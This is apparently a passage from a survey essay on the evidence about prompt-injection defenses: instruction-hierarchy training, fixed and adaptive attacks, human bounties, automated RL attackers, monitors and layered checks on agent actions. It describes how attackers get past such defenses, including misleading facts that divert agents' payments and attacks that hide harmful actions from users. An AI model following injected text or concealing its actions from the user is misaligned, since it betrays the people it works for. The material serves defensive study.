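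### What a perfect score leaves open

When a model scores 1.00 on a fixed test, its true failure rate may still be above zero, even for attacks of the same kind. If each of 300 attacks independently had a 1% chance of success, the model would still resist all of them with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no successes in 300 attacks therefore cannot comfortably rule out a 1% rate, at which an attacker who sent a thousand such messages would succeed about ten times.

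A more serious difficulty is that the calculation assumes the next attack will come from the same source as the list, but an attacker will discard whatever fails and look elsewhere. In the earlier example, a layer let through 1% of easy attacks and 91% of hard ones. A list of only easy attacks would show 99% robustness and wouldn't measure how the layer handles hard ones. The attacks in public lists tend to become easier to block, since developers train against them and fix what they find.

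Developers also cannot use a saturated test to compare later models, because two models could both score 1.00 and still differ greatly in how they handle a new kind of injection.

The gap has appeared in tests. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to disregard instructions in the data it processes, rose from 2% to 96% when attackers adapted to it. Guo and colleagues' own trained model had saturated the internal benchmark, but people who could refine their attacks still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks.

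Fixed tests remain informative when a model does badly on them. If a model fails against a published attack, anyone who copies that attack may succeed, and the untrained GPT-5-Mini failed on more than half of OpenAI's internal list. Removing that weakness helps against casual attackers. The results are good evidence that training stops much of what such people send, but they provide very little basis for estimating how often it would stop a determined attacker.

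### Stray instructions that nobody planted

*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of threats to AI agents, separates deliberate prompt injection from the kind that arises when everyone is behaving normally. The distinction matters for testing because casual attacks usually contain recognizable wording, such as a claim of special authority or an instruction to forget what came before. The sample command in Willison's release notes that made someone's demonstration chatbot act like a gerbil contained neither. A model that had learned to spot the wording of attacks might resist many of them and still follow a command in the release notes. On the other hand, accidental instructions aren't written to persuade anybody, which ought to make them easier to resist.

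Models can get confused when the text they are asked to process is itself a task. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, asked models to rewrite, proofread, translate or restyle texts such as math problems, coding requests and quiz questions. A model asked to translate a math problem, for example, should translate it, not solve it. Even the most advanced models they tested often failed to do what the user wanted, and explicitly prompting the models to separate the task from the text did not prevent the confusion.

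In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) inserted single trivia questions into documents that a model had to translate, edit or search. About a third of the questions came with no attack wording, and models answered those 12.0% of the time, averaged over 48 combinations of model, reasoning setting and defense. When the question came with a false announcement that the original task was finished, the rate was 37.0%. Stray questions can therefore divert a model even without attack wording, though an off-topic trivia question is a crude stand-in for the stray text in real documents.

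The tests in *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) most closely resemble the documents people handle in ordinary office work. Each test case has one main task and a reference text containing three stray instructions, taken from a pool of more than 40. The instructions appear as editing notes, to-do items, forwarded remarks or leftover interface text, such as a suggestion about the output format. A model passes only if it does the task, keeps the required format and acts on none of the three stray instructions.

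In Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the larger models did worse. Without a separate reasoning step, the smallest passed 66.0% of cases and the largest passed 37.6%. The scoring is strict, so failures look more frequent than they are for any one instruction. If the stray instructions caused all the failures and did so independently, the smallest model would have resisted each one about 87% of the time and the largest about 72%.

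Su and colleagues attribute the decline to over-interpretation, in which a more capable model infers a structure in the document and treats some notes in it as meant for the model. Reasoning before answering worsened results for the conventional Qwen3 models, up to about 32 billion parameters, but improved them for three others that activate only part of their network for each word. Small models may not be robust in a useful sense, since they may leave a note alone because they fail to recognize it as something they could act on.

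Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for ignoring the stray instructions, and reported improvements of up to 15.5% with no loss in general instruction following. Because their method resembles hierarchy training, this result is a reason to expect that hierarchy training would help too.

The claim that trained precedence stops accidental injection is plausible, but it rests mostly on inference from attacks. In all three formats that Su and colleagues used, the cluttered document arrives in a user message, and in two the main task also comes from the user. Role labels cannot separate the task from the document when both have the user's rank. A hierarchy that denies authority to tool output might do much better if the same document arrived as a search result, but none of these studies isolates the effect by giving a model harmless stray instructions in tool results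 before and after hierarchy training.

Agents face an additional difficulty because some of the instructions they come across are useful. A programming agent may need to follow the setup steps in a project's documentation, but the same file may contain commands unrelated to its task. *No More, No Less* (2026) tests this with a benchmark for command-line agents, which puts helpful cues and distractors in the same places. According to the paper, existing defenses learn to ignore anything from the environment that looks like an instruction. An agent that learned this thoroughly would ignore the helpful cues along with the distractors.

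### What a model loses by ignoring text

The training that made GPT-5-Mini more robust also made it worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against o1, on questions chosen to represent what people ask ChatGPT, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences in style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its results on science and math questions barely changed. Guo and colleagues describe the two falls as slight regressions. OpenAI's announcement prints the same figures under the heading "No capability regressions", which is hard to reconcile with the two falls.

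The evidence on needless refusals is better, though the large improvement was limited to tasks like those the model had trained on. On those tasks, the trained model's score for avoiding such refusals rose from 0.79 to 1.00. On a similar test adapted from Tensor Trust, a public collection of attacks from an online game, it went from 0.91 to 0.90, so training caused almost no increase in needless refusals there.

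Neither of these checks would detect a model that leaves a sentence out of a document without saying so. Hermon and colleagues designed their benchmark to detect such omissions. In one example, a model has to translate an English text on the UN's development goals into Spanish, and the text contains the question of what to call a group of crows. If the model answers "murder", the question has hijacked it. If the model translates the question into Spanish, it has treated the question as part of the text. If the translation omits the question, the model has suppressed it. An ordinary injection test gives the last two responses the same full score.

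Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of cases in which the model did not answer the question, and fidelity as the share in which it did not drop the question. No configuration scored high on both measures. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had 96.5% fidelity but 47.8% security. The SecAlign version had 99.3% security but 71.0% fidelity. The smaller SecAlign model also had 99.3% security, with 73.9% fidelity.

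The full figures show a better result for SecAlign than a straight exchange of faithfulness for safety. SecAlign raised the share of cases in which the larger Llama model handled the question as part of the text from 57.1% to 70.1%. It converted many hijackings into correct translations and edits, and a smaller but substantial number into omissions, which raised suppression from 3.5% to 29.0%. Fidelity alone does not capture this improvement because a model that answers the question has not dropped it, so fidelity can be high even in a model that attackers hijack half the time.

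Other defenses had worse tradeoffs. DefensiveTokens, which places a few specially trained tokens in front of the input, had an attack success rate almost as low as SecAlign's on the smaller Llama model, but the model dropped the inserted question in 53.7% of cases. Among the cases where the attack had succeeded against the undefended model, SecAlign produced faithful handling 54.0% of the time, about twice the 26.8% for DefensiveTokens.

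Hermon and colleagues blame the training targets, arguing that instruction-hierarchy training and similar methods teach a model to ignore instructions in data but never to process the same words when the task requires it. This criticism is only partly fair to Wallace and colleagues. One of their training examples asks for the main verbs in a text, and the correct answer includes the verbs in the injected instruction. The criticism does fit their browsing examples, where the target is the answer to a page without the injection.

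Better training targets recover much of the lost fidelity. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model further to prefer faithful handling to omission, and omission to hijacking. On document-editing tasks, which they kept out of this training, suppression fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model answered the inserted question in fewer than 1% of cases. Letting a model reason before it answers also helped. At the highest reasoning setting they compared, average security rose by 12.6 points and fidelity fell by only 0.9. Both measures reduced the trade-off between security and fidelity, but neither removed it.

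For text that remains ambiguous, the right policy depends on the application. Let α be the probability that a passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of a hijacking and C_fid the cost of dropping a legitimate passage. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of αC_sec, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α)C_fid. Dropping is cheaper when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

If a hijacking does 99 times as much harm as an omission, as it might for an agent that makes payments, the model should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. In a translation service where an omission is nine times as harmful as a hijacking, it should keep anything with less than a 90% chance. A model that applies the same threshold to both jobs will be wrong in at least one of them. The formula covers only keeping or dropping text, but with an instruction hierarchy, the model can ideally keep the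 text and give it no authority.

The benchmark is limited evidence about hierarchies. Its attacks are fixed, and although one of its four added defenses is designed to help models distinguish ranks, OpenAI's training data is not among them. In a separate test with 252 tool-using scenarios, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash resisted every attack, with fidelity between 53.2% and 72.6%. The undefended Llama models scored only 40.9% and 44.0% for fidelity in the same test, so models drop text from tool results even without a special defense.

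### Attacks that give no orders

The injections described so far all tell the model to do something, but an attacker can often get the same result by lying about the facts. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, call this task tampering. In their example, an agent is settling a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorizes $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a false description of the refund policy that supports a refund of $1,074.99. The agent still carries out the user's task, but it refunds the wrong amount.

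Zhang and colleagues define an injection by authority, not wording. Planted text counts as an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. For example, a lie from the buyer about what is wrong with the item would be misinformation, but an attempt by the buyer to change the refund policy would be an injection.

They built 90 cases of this kind in three simulated workplaces: a company's internal assistant, a bot that maintains a software project, and a marketplace's dispute desk. For each case, they wrote up to six kinds of planted text, all aimed at the same harmful outcome. One kind states the outcome the attacker wants and is closest to a conventional injection. The others misstate the rule that applies, the consequences of an action, the available options, the meaning of something the agent has seen, or the current situation. They tested five models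 on 1,343 of these texts, and on 90 that combined several kinds, with and without seven defenses.

| What the planted text targets | No defense | User's request repeated | Suspicious text removed | Tool-use policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | 15.0% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| The rule that applies | 21.2% | 10.9% | 5.4% | 18.6% |
| Consequences | 13.7% | 7.9% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| Available options | 19.0% | 12.7% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
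| Meaning of an observation | 12.4% | 7.4% | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| Current state | 18.6% | 15.8% | 12.1% | 18.1% |

Attack success rates here are averaged over the five models. Without a defense, false statements about rules, options or the current state worked more often than conventional injections, which state the attacker's objective. A defense that finds and removes injected text nearly eliminated successful conventional injections, but about two thirds of the successes from misstating the current state remained. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted text aimed at its objective, it identified the text as manipulation 69.2% of the time. It did so least often when it resisted false claims about the current state or the meaning of an observation.

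Zhang and colleagues did not test any model before and after hierarchy training, so judging whether a ranking of instructions helps here depends partly on reasoning rather than measurement. Under the formal rule, the user's instruction to refund the authorized amount defines a set of acceptable responses that contains one refund. The buyer's lie changes which refund the model believes is in that set but doesn't add a competing set, so a model could apply the ranking perfectly and still pay $1,074.99.

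That conclusion is slightly too strong for this benchmark, because in every case the user's request either settles the decision or points to a record or procedure that does. A model that held firmly to the request would look up the order record and ignore the buyer's figure. Most runs ended well even without a defense, and when two of the models openly resisted, they cited the source the user had designated about 99% of the time. Closer attention to higher-ranked instructions should therefore help somewhat. Repeating the user's request after every tool result, shown in the second column of the table, is an indirect test of this because it also directs the model back to its instructions. It cut the success of objective attacks by 58%, but the success of false statements about the current state by only 15%.

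Outside a benchmark, users rarely specify which record should settle each question. Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases because an agent may be unable to verify, when it has to decide, which source has authority. A ranking of instructions would be less useful there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reaches a similar view from a computer security perspective. Even an agent that follows no outside instruction can take a corrupted value from hostile data and pass it to a tool.

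Task tampering is also a problem for the layering argument, which relies on permissions to catch what the trained model misses. The tool-use policy in the last column limits which tools an agent may use and what it may pass to them, but it only reduced the average attack success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%. The dispute agent has to be able to issue refunds, and the policy had no independent source for the correct amount. A stricter system, CaMeL, tracks where each value came from and accepts an amount or a recipient only from a trusted field. It held the attack success rate to 1.3%, but agents running under it completed only 13.3% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% with no defense.

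## Tests against attackers who adapt

An attacker who fails can rewrite the text and try again. A trained hierarchy may not stop every rewrite, so its value against such an attacker depends on how many rewrites a successful attack takes and how much effort each one requires.

Most published tests with adaptive attackers give the attacker a large budget and record only whether the defense breaks. A few also count the attempts, and those counts make hierarchy training look more effective than the success rates do.

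### Twelve defenses and a large budget

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these tests in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were introduced in papers that reported attack success rates near zero. Three defenses reword or rearrange the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four add a detector that screens text, and two run a hidden check that should fail when there is an injection.

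The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient methods use a model's internal values to calculate which changes to a text would make an attack more likely to succeed. Reinforcement learning trains one model to write attacks on another. Search methods have a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts. The fourth kind came from people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the researchers chose the methods they expected to work best, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses.

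Of the 12, Meta SecAlign is the closest to a trained hierarchy. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated office and travel tasks. When Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on scenarios from the same benchmark, it succeeded in 96% of them. They concluded that the training gives essentially no protection against adaptive attackers.

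That conclusion may not apply to every trained hierarchy. Meta SecAlign was trained on attack templates written in advance, in conversations without tools. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training has produced meaningful robustness only when it keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, so Meta SecAlign's failure is weak evidence about their model.

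The study also measures whether a defense can be broken, but not how much work that takes. Nasr and colleagues say they assume an attacker with ample computing power, as security researchers usually do, and leave the difficulty of each break to later work. With enough computing power, an attacker can reach a 96% success rate against both a defense that doubles the work required and one that multiplies it by fifty.

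The study left out one group of defenses, which includes CaMeL. These systems set the plan of action before the model reads any untrusted text, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore cover prompts, trained models and detectors, but provide little evidence about controls outside the model.

### How many queries a break took

The main results cover each defense alone, but an appendix combines several with Meta SecAlign and reports how many queries the search attack needed. The table compares Meta SecAlign with Llama 3.3 70B, the model its developers started from. The last column gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Meta SecAlign completed with each defense.

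| Added defense | Success against Llama | Median queries | Success against Meta SecAlign | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 22 | 95% | 53.5 | 68% |
| Protect AI | 94% | 22 | 94% | 61 | 34% |
| Model Armor | 82% | 22 | 82% | 70 | 58% |
| MELON | 95% | 13 | 84% | 77 | 60% |
| PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 64% | 93 | 38% |

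Training alone raised the median from 14 queries to 37. Adding a detector raised it to between 53.5 and 93, about four to seven times the undefended median. In all five pairings, the median rose by more than the sum of the two defenses' separate increases. For example, training alone added 23 queries and Model Armor alone added 8, which would bring the undefended median of 14 to 45, but the two together raised it to 70.

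This is mildly encouraging for layering, because the attack on most of these detectors received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. An attacker with that information can search the layers one at a time, and the total effort then comes closest to just the sum of the effort for each layer. But a program can easily send 93 queries, and the attacks still broke most of the pairings more than 80% of the time.

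The medians exclude scenarios in which the attack had not succeeded after 800 queries, so they understate the protection from a defense that stops many attacks outright. PIGuard and Meta SecAlign together withstood all 800 queries in 36% of scenarios, but they completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as Meta SecAlign alone. A detector set to interfere less would presumably stop fewer attacks.

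Nasr and colleagues argue that adding more detectors does not solve the underlying problem. They concede that detectors are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which makes them a useful but limited part of a broader defense. The evidence from fixed attacks supports the same claim about hierarchy training.

People did better than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But hundreds of people could try each scenario, and the best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75% of them, so a defense that at least one person always breaks may still stop many individual attackers.

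### Paying people to break GPT-5-Mini

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of hierarchy training on attackers more directly, by having people attack the same model before and after the training. They recruited 127 remote workers across the United States, with education ranging from high school diplomas to PhDs, and let them refine their attacks as they went.

Each worker took on ten combinations of a system and a type of task, such as getting the model to reveal a PIN it was told to keep secret. For every worker assigned to a combination, the researchers added $30 to its bounty, which the workers who succeeded shared. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the bounty was usually $510. Workers earned more from a combination when fewer others broke it, which encouraged effort on the hard ones and discouraged workers from sharing their methods.

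There were three systems: GPT-5-Mini, the version with hierarchy training, and the trained version with an output monitor that could overrule it.

| System | Tasks | Mean attempts per task | Success per task | Reported success per attempt | Expected attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 0.015 | about 67 |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.004 | about 250 |
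| After training, with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.002 | about 500 |

Training cut the success rate per task by two thirds, even though the workers made about 60% more attempts against the trained model. This is the best evidence so far that training a hierarchy makes deliberate attacks harder, because the workers could adapt to the defense and only the training had changed.

The last column is calculated from the column before it. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, regardless of earlier attempts, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. By this measure, training nearly quadrupled the number of attempts needed, and the monitor doubled it again.

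These figures are less exact than they look. The reported success per attempt differs from the success rate per task divided by the mean number of attempts, which gives 0.011, 0.0022 and 0.0016, or about 91, 448 and 607 attempts for each broken task. By this calculation, training raises the number of attempts needed fivefold, but the monitor adds only about a third. Rounding adds uncertainty, since a reported 0.002 could mean anything from 400 to 667 attempts. The two calculations give fairly similar estimates of training's effect but different estimates of the monitor's.

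Attempts are also not independent. A worker who sees why one message failed can write a better one, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. But some workers may never succeed at a particular task, however long they try. An average of 250 attempts could describe a skilled attacker who needs 30 and several others who would need thousands.

Success per attempt also depends heavily on who is attacking. In the competition Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3% of attempts on one scenario succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defense, and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard screening the text. A filter is unlikely to make the same attack more effective, so the gap probably reflects differences in the participants and what they had already learned. The expected attempts in the table are useful for comparing the three systems, but a company cannot use them to predict how many attempts its own assistant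 would withstand.

The test also used the types of task on which the model had been trained. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page to misdirect an agent faces a different problem, which may be easier or harder.

### Why a copy of the model helped as a monitor

The monitor was a copy of the model it checked. It received the rules of the hierarchy and the whole conversation, then scored the response from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the rules. If the monitor found a violation, the attack counted as a failure. One might expect a copy to make the same mistakes as the original, and the results on fixed attacks gave little reason to add a monitor.

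Guo and colleagues tried five additions to the model on their fixed tests:

- repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one;
- explaining the hierarchy in the system message;
- the output monitor;
- a copy of the model that rewrites the response to follow the rules better;
- a copy that picks the best of four responses.

Repetition and rewriting both made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, with a slight loss of general capability. For the trained model, small gains in robustness came with larger losses of capability, and some of the additions made it both less robust and less capable.

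The monitor did better against an attacker that could learn. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails to attack the hierarchy-trained model, which stayed fixed. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose during training. With the monitor in place, the rate stayed lower on all three groups of tasks.

These results are compatible. On the fixed tests, the trained model already resisted about 94% of attacks, so a monitor had few failures to catch and many chances to object to good answers. An adaptive attacker keeps producing new failures, which gives the monitor more to catch. The attacker must also elicit a response that breaks the rules but looks acceptable to a monitor that can see them. Judging a finished response is a different task from writing one under the influence of the attacker's text, so a copy of the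 model can catch some of the model's own mistakes. An attacker that learns from its successes also learns more slowly when the monitor blocks some of them.

Among the human attackers, the success rate with the monitor was about 61% of the rate without it. This figure compares separate campaigns, and workers facing the monitor could adapt to it, so it isn't the share of successful attacks on the model that the monitor would miss. Measuring that share would require running the monitor on the attacks that beat the unmonitored model, which nobody did. The workers also made fewer attempts against the monitored system, so some of the decline may reflect less effort.

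The percentages also come from small counts, 31 successes in 265 tasks without the monitor and 19 in 268 with it. If the tasks were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with the monitor to the rate without it would run from about 35% to 105%, which just includes no effect. The drop from 98 successes to 31 after hierarchy training is far too large to be explained by chance. The main evidence for the monitor is that attacks succeeded less often with it in both the human and automated tests, but neither test establishes how much protection it adds.

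### Attackers that learn once

With reinforcement learning, an attacker needs to train an attacking model only once. RL-Hammer (Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains the model against an undefended target and a defended one at the same time, so that it has some early successes to learn from. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that works better when successes are rare, and tested both methods on the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign.

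Their attacker was a small open model with 4 billion parameters. It trained on 100 examples from one set of questions and answers, then attacked 1,700 cases across 13 benchmarks, 12 of which it had never seen. The table gives average success rates over the benchmarks and the total queries to the defended model, including those used in training.

| Attack | Success on one attempt | Success within ten | Total queries |
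|---|---|---|---|
| Combined fixed templates | 7% | not reported | not reported |
| Best search method | 21% | not reported | 194,140 |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% | 47,000 |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% | 32,000 |

The search method starts over on each case and uses about 114 queries each time. The PISmith attacker used 15,000 queries in training and could then write an attack that usually worked the first time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the adjustments for rare successes, reached a success rate of only 5%. An evaluator who had used only that method would have judged Meta SecAlign highly robust. Similarly, the monitor in Guo and colleagues' experiment slowed one learning method, but another might have got past it sooner.

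Yin and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests what an agent decides to do next after reading an injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% to 3% of the time, while the trained attacker succeeded 99% of the time on a single attempt. No fixed attack succeeded against the newer GPT-5-nano, but 95% of the trained attacker's attacks did.

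AgentDojo was harder for the attacker, since an attack there must get the agent to choose the right tool and fill in valid details. Against GPT-5-nano, the attacker succeeded on 24% of single attempts and within ten attempts in 38% of cases. After the attacker trained on a wider range of agent tasks, these rates rose to 52% and 75%. Both targets are small models, and larger ones may resist attacks better.

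### What a large competition adds

Public competitions draw on a wider range of ideas than a single automated attacker does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed in 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user.

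Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers' training methods seemed to matter more than general capability, which had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with resistance. But the competition results don't show how much of the difference comes from hierarchy training, because the models differ in many other ways.

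The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, even for the most resistant models. Participants had not run out of attacks by the end. But results varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. Nobody succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper limit for attacks confined to one turn. Participants could read the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a stranger sending an email would have to guess both. Most of the models also had their separate reasoning step turned off. But even a low success rate can matter when an agent reads thousands of outside documents a day.

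The successful attacks were often reusable. When the researchers reran a selection of them on every model, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. One participant's template worked, with minimal changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks transferred poorly from weaker models to stronger ones, and none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore save effort by breaking a strong model and reusing the attack on weaker ones, but cannot count on attacks developed on a weak model to break the strongest.

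Successful attacks were also cheap. The $40,000 prize pool came to less than $5 for each one, though people enter such competitions for practice and reputation as well as money.

Gray Swan ran further rounds of the competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model in a real product. Such a contest is closer to what an attacker would face in deployment than a contest against models alone.

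### Newer models and stronger attackers

The newest models resist the attacks that people found in these competitions much better than earlier models did. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the arena's attacks succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude when testers replay them. But the replayed attacks were written for older models and aren't adapted to the new ones. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built an automated attacker to test whether the newest models also resist attacks made for them.

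Their test measures unusually directly whether models follow the hierarchy. In each of 100 scenarios, a tool returns text instructing the agent to do something harmless but unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a health measurement while booking a tutor. To pass, a model has to recognize that instructions in a tool result have no authority, because it can't rely on the action being dangerous. However, the models may have been more likely to carry out these harmless actions than a theft.

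The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make a combined 320 attempts per scenario. The researchers turned off the safety classifiers and other protections around the Gemini models, so those results are for the models alone. Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest, resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66% after all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% after 150 attempts and 10% after 320. Three leading open-weight models resisted in no more than 5% after 150 attempts and 1% after 320.

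Gemini 4 Argon's decline also shows that assuming attempts are independent can be misleading. If its chance of failing had stayed constant across attempts, it would have resisted in about 74% of scenarios after 320 attempts. The observed rate was lower, which suggests that the attackers were learning as they went, although with 100 scenarios the difference could be due to chance.

The results depended heavily on the attacker's strength. When weaker Gemini models attacked, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 attempts. It failed only against copies of itself, in 13% of scenarios. A developer who tests a new model with last year's attacker may therefore record a perfect score that won't hold once attackers have access to a stronger model.

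Attackers also did better with more information. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attackers running the same model in 73% of scenarios when they could not see its reasoning, and in 61% when they could. Letting attackers carry lessons from one scenario to the next helped them far more. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked with no initial strategies, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios if the attackers could not save what had worked, and in 5% if they could.

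Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should use defense in depth rather than rely on hardening the model alone. Their experiment supports the case against relying on the model better than the case for defense in depth, because the main tests did not measure how the attackers would fare against a full set of layers. In a smaller comparison, they attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's surrounding protections switched on and found injections that worked in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. The model did much worse alone, but the test with protections used a weaker attacker, a smaller budget and different requested actions, so the protections may account for only part of the improvement.

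### When a higher price protects

Whether an increase in attempts deters anyone depends on what the attempts cost and what a success is worth. Let p be the chance that one attempt on the live system succeeds, c the cost of making it, d the chance that it exposes the attacker, and L the loss that exposure brings. Let F be the cost of developing the attack beforehand, and N the number of successes that share it. If attempts are independent and an exposed attacker can absorb the loss and start again, then

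expected cost per success = F/N + (c + dL)/p

An attack is worth making when its payoff is larger than this.

Suppose an attacker spends nothing on preparation, each attempt costs $1, and nobody is watching. At the rates Guo and colleagues report, a successful attack would cost about $67 against GPT-5-Mini, $250 after hierarchy training and $500 with the monitor. Training would deter an attacker who hoped to make $100 but not one who expected $10,000, which is the kind Willison had in mind.

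Suppose each attempt also carries a 1% chance of exposure, which would cost the attacker $1,000 in lost accounts and equipment. The three prices become about $730, $2,750 and $5,500. Hierarchy training now adds about $2,000 to the cost of a success instead of about $180. That increase is the strongest reason for counting a fallible layer as a security measure. It depends on a monitoring team that notices failures and can act on them.

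Automation weakens the argument because it improves every term in the formula for the attacker. It makes attempts cheap, and an attacker who practices on a private copy of the model risks no exposure during practice. The PISmith attacker needed 15,000 training queries, which is 15 per success if spread over a thousand later successes. It then needed an average of only 1.15 attempts on the live target, so a monitoring team would see very few failures. With the same $1 attempts and the same risk of exposure, the live part of the attack would cost about $13 instead of $2,750.

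The two prices come from different models and tasks, so comparing them illustrates the mechanism but does not measure the gap. The mechanism is still general. If the same text works against every user of a model, a defense that makes the first break expensive gives little protection to users attacked later, and millions of people may rely on the same model.

Attackers can reuse an attack only to a limited extent. Anyone can download Meta SecAlign and practice on it in private, but someone attacking a hosted model has to send practice queries to the company that runs it, which may notice them. The strongest models resist attacks developed on weak ones. Attacks can also be unreliable even on the model they first beat, and they lose their value when the developer replaces that model. Old competition attacks do poorly against recent models, which suggests that this happens fairly quickly. An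 attacker who has to keep developing new attacks can use each one on only a limited number of victims.

Developers can also automate attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that improves through self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, which the paper calls "highly robust" to prompt injection. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and the paper acknowledges that the attacker had less practice with images and other media, with attacks that unfold over several turns, and with jailbreaks that seek prohibited content. Such training can make a model harder to attack before it is released, but it has to cover many kinds of attack, because an attacker needs only one that it missed.

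## Measurements of whether model-based layers fail together

Measuring how often two layers fail together requires running both on the same inputs and counting the inputs that both miss. Few researchers have done this for layers built from language models. Yang did it for checks on the actions of AI agents, and Alotaibi and Ahmed for defenses against jailbreaks. Neither study included a trained instruction hierarchy, so their results apply to the layering argument only by analogy.

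### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang tested five gates, which check each action an agent proposes, such as running a command or changing a database, before it takes effect. One gate was a list of 174 fixed rules that each search the action's text for a pattern. The other four were LLM judges, chat models that read the action and return a verdict. Three came from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. All five checked the same 1,119 written actions, of which 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed and 180 should get a warning.

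The experiment assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, as happens in a real system after a trained hierarchy has failed. The judges saw the proposed action but not its human-written description, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the danger.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their failures were independent, they would both have missed about 1.1%, or six actions. They both missed 29, or 5.2%. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge. But the rules and one of those judges both missed only seven actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

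These figures count an action as caught if the gate sent it to a person for review. Under Yang's strict definition, only a block counts. The OpenAI judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review, so its miss rate is 1.4% under the lenient definition and 9.8% under the strict one. Which figure is right depends on whether anyone reads the escalations. The choice of definition reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favor of the judge that sent actions for review most often.

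### How many layers a stack is worth

To compare stacks whose members differ in accuracy, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. If k layers each missed a share g of attacks and failed independently, their joint miss rate would be gᵏ. The formula solves for k. For the two judges above, it gives ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the pair does the work of 1.3 independent layers.

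The table gives the results under the strict definition.

| Stack | Dangerous actions missed by every member (of 560) | Equivalent layers | Equivalent layers if failures overlapped fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three judges from Anthropic | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
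| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

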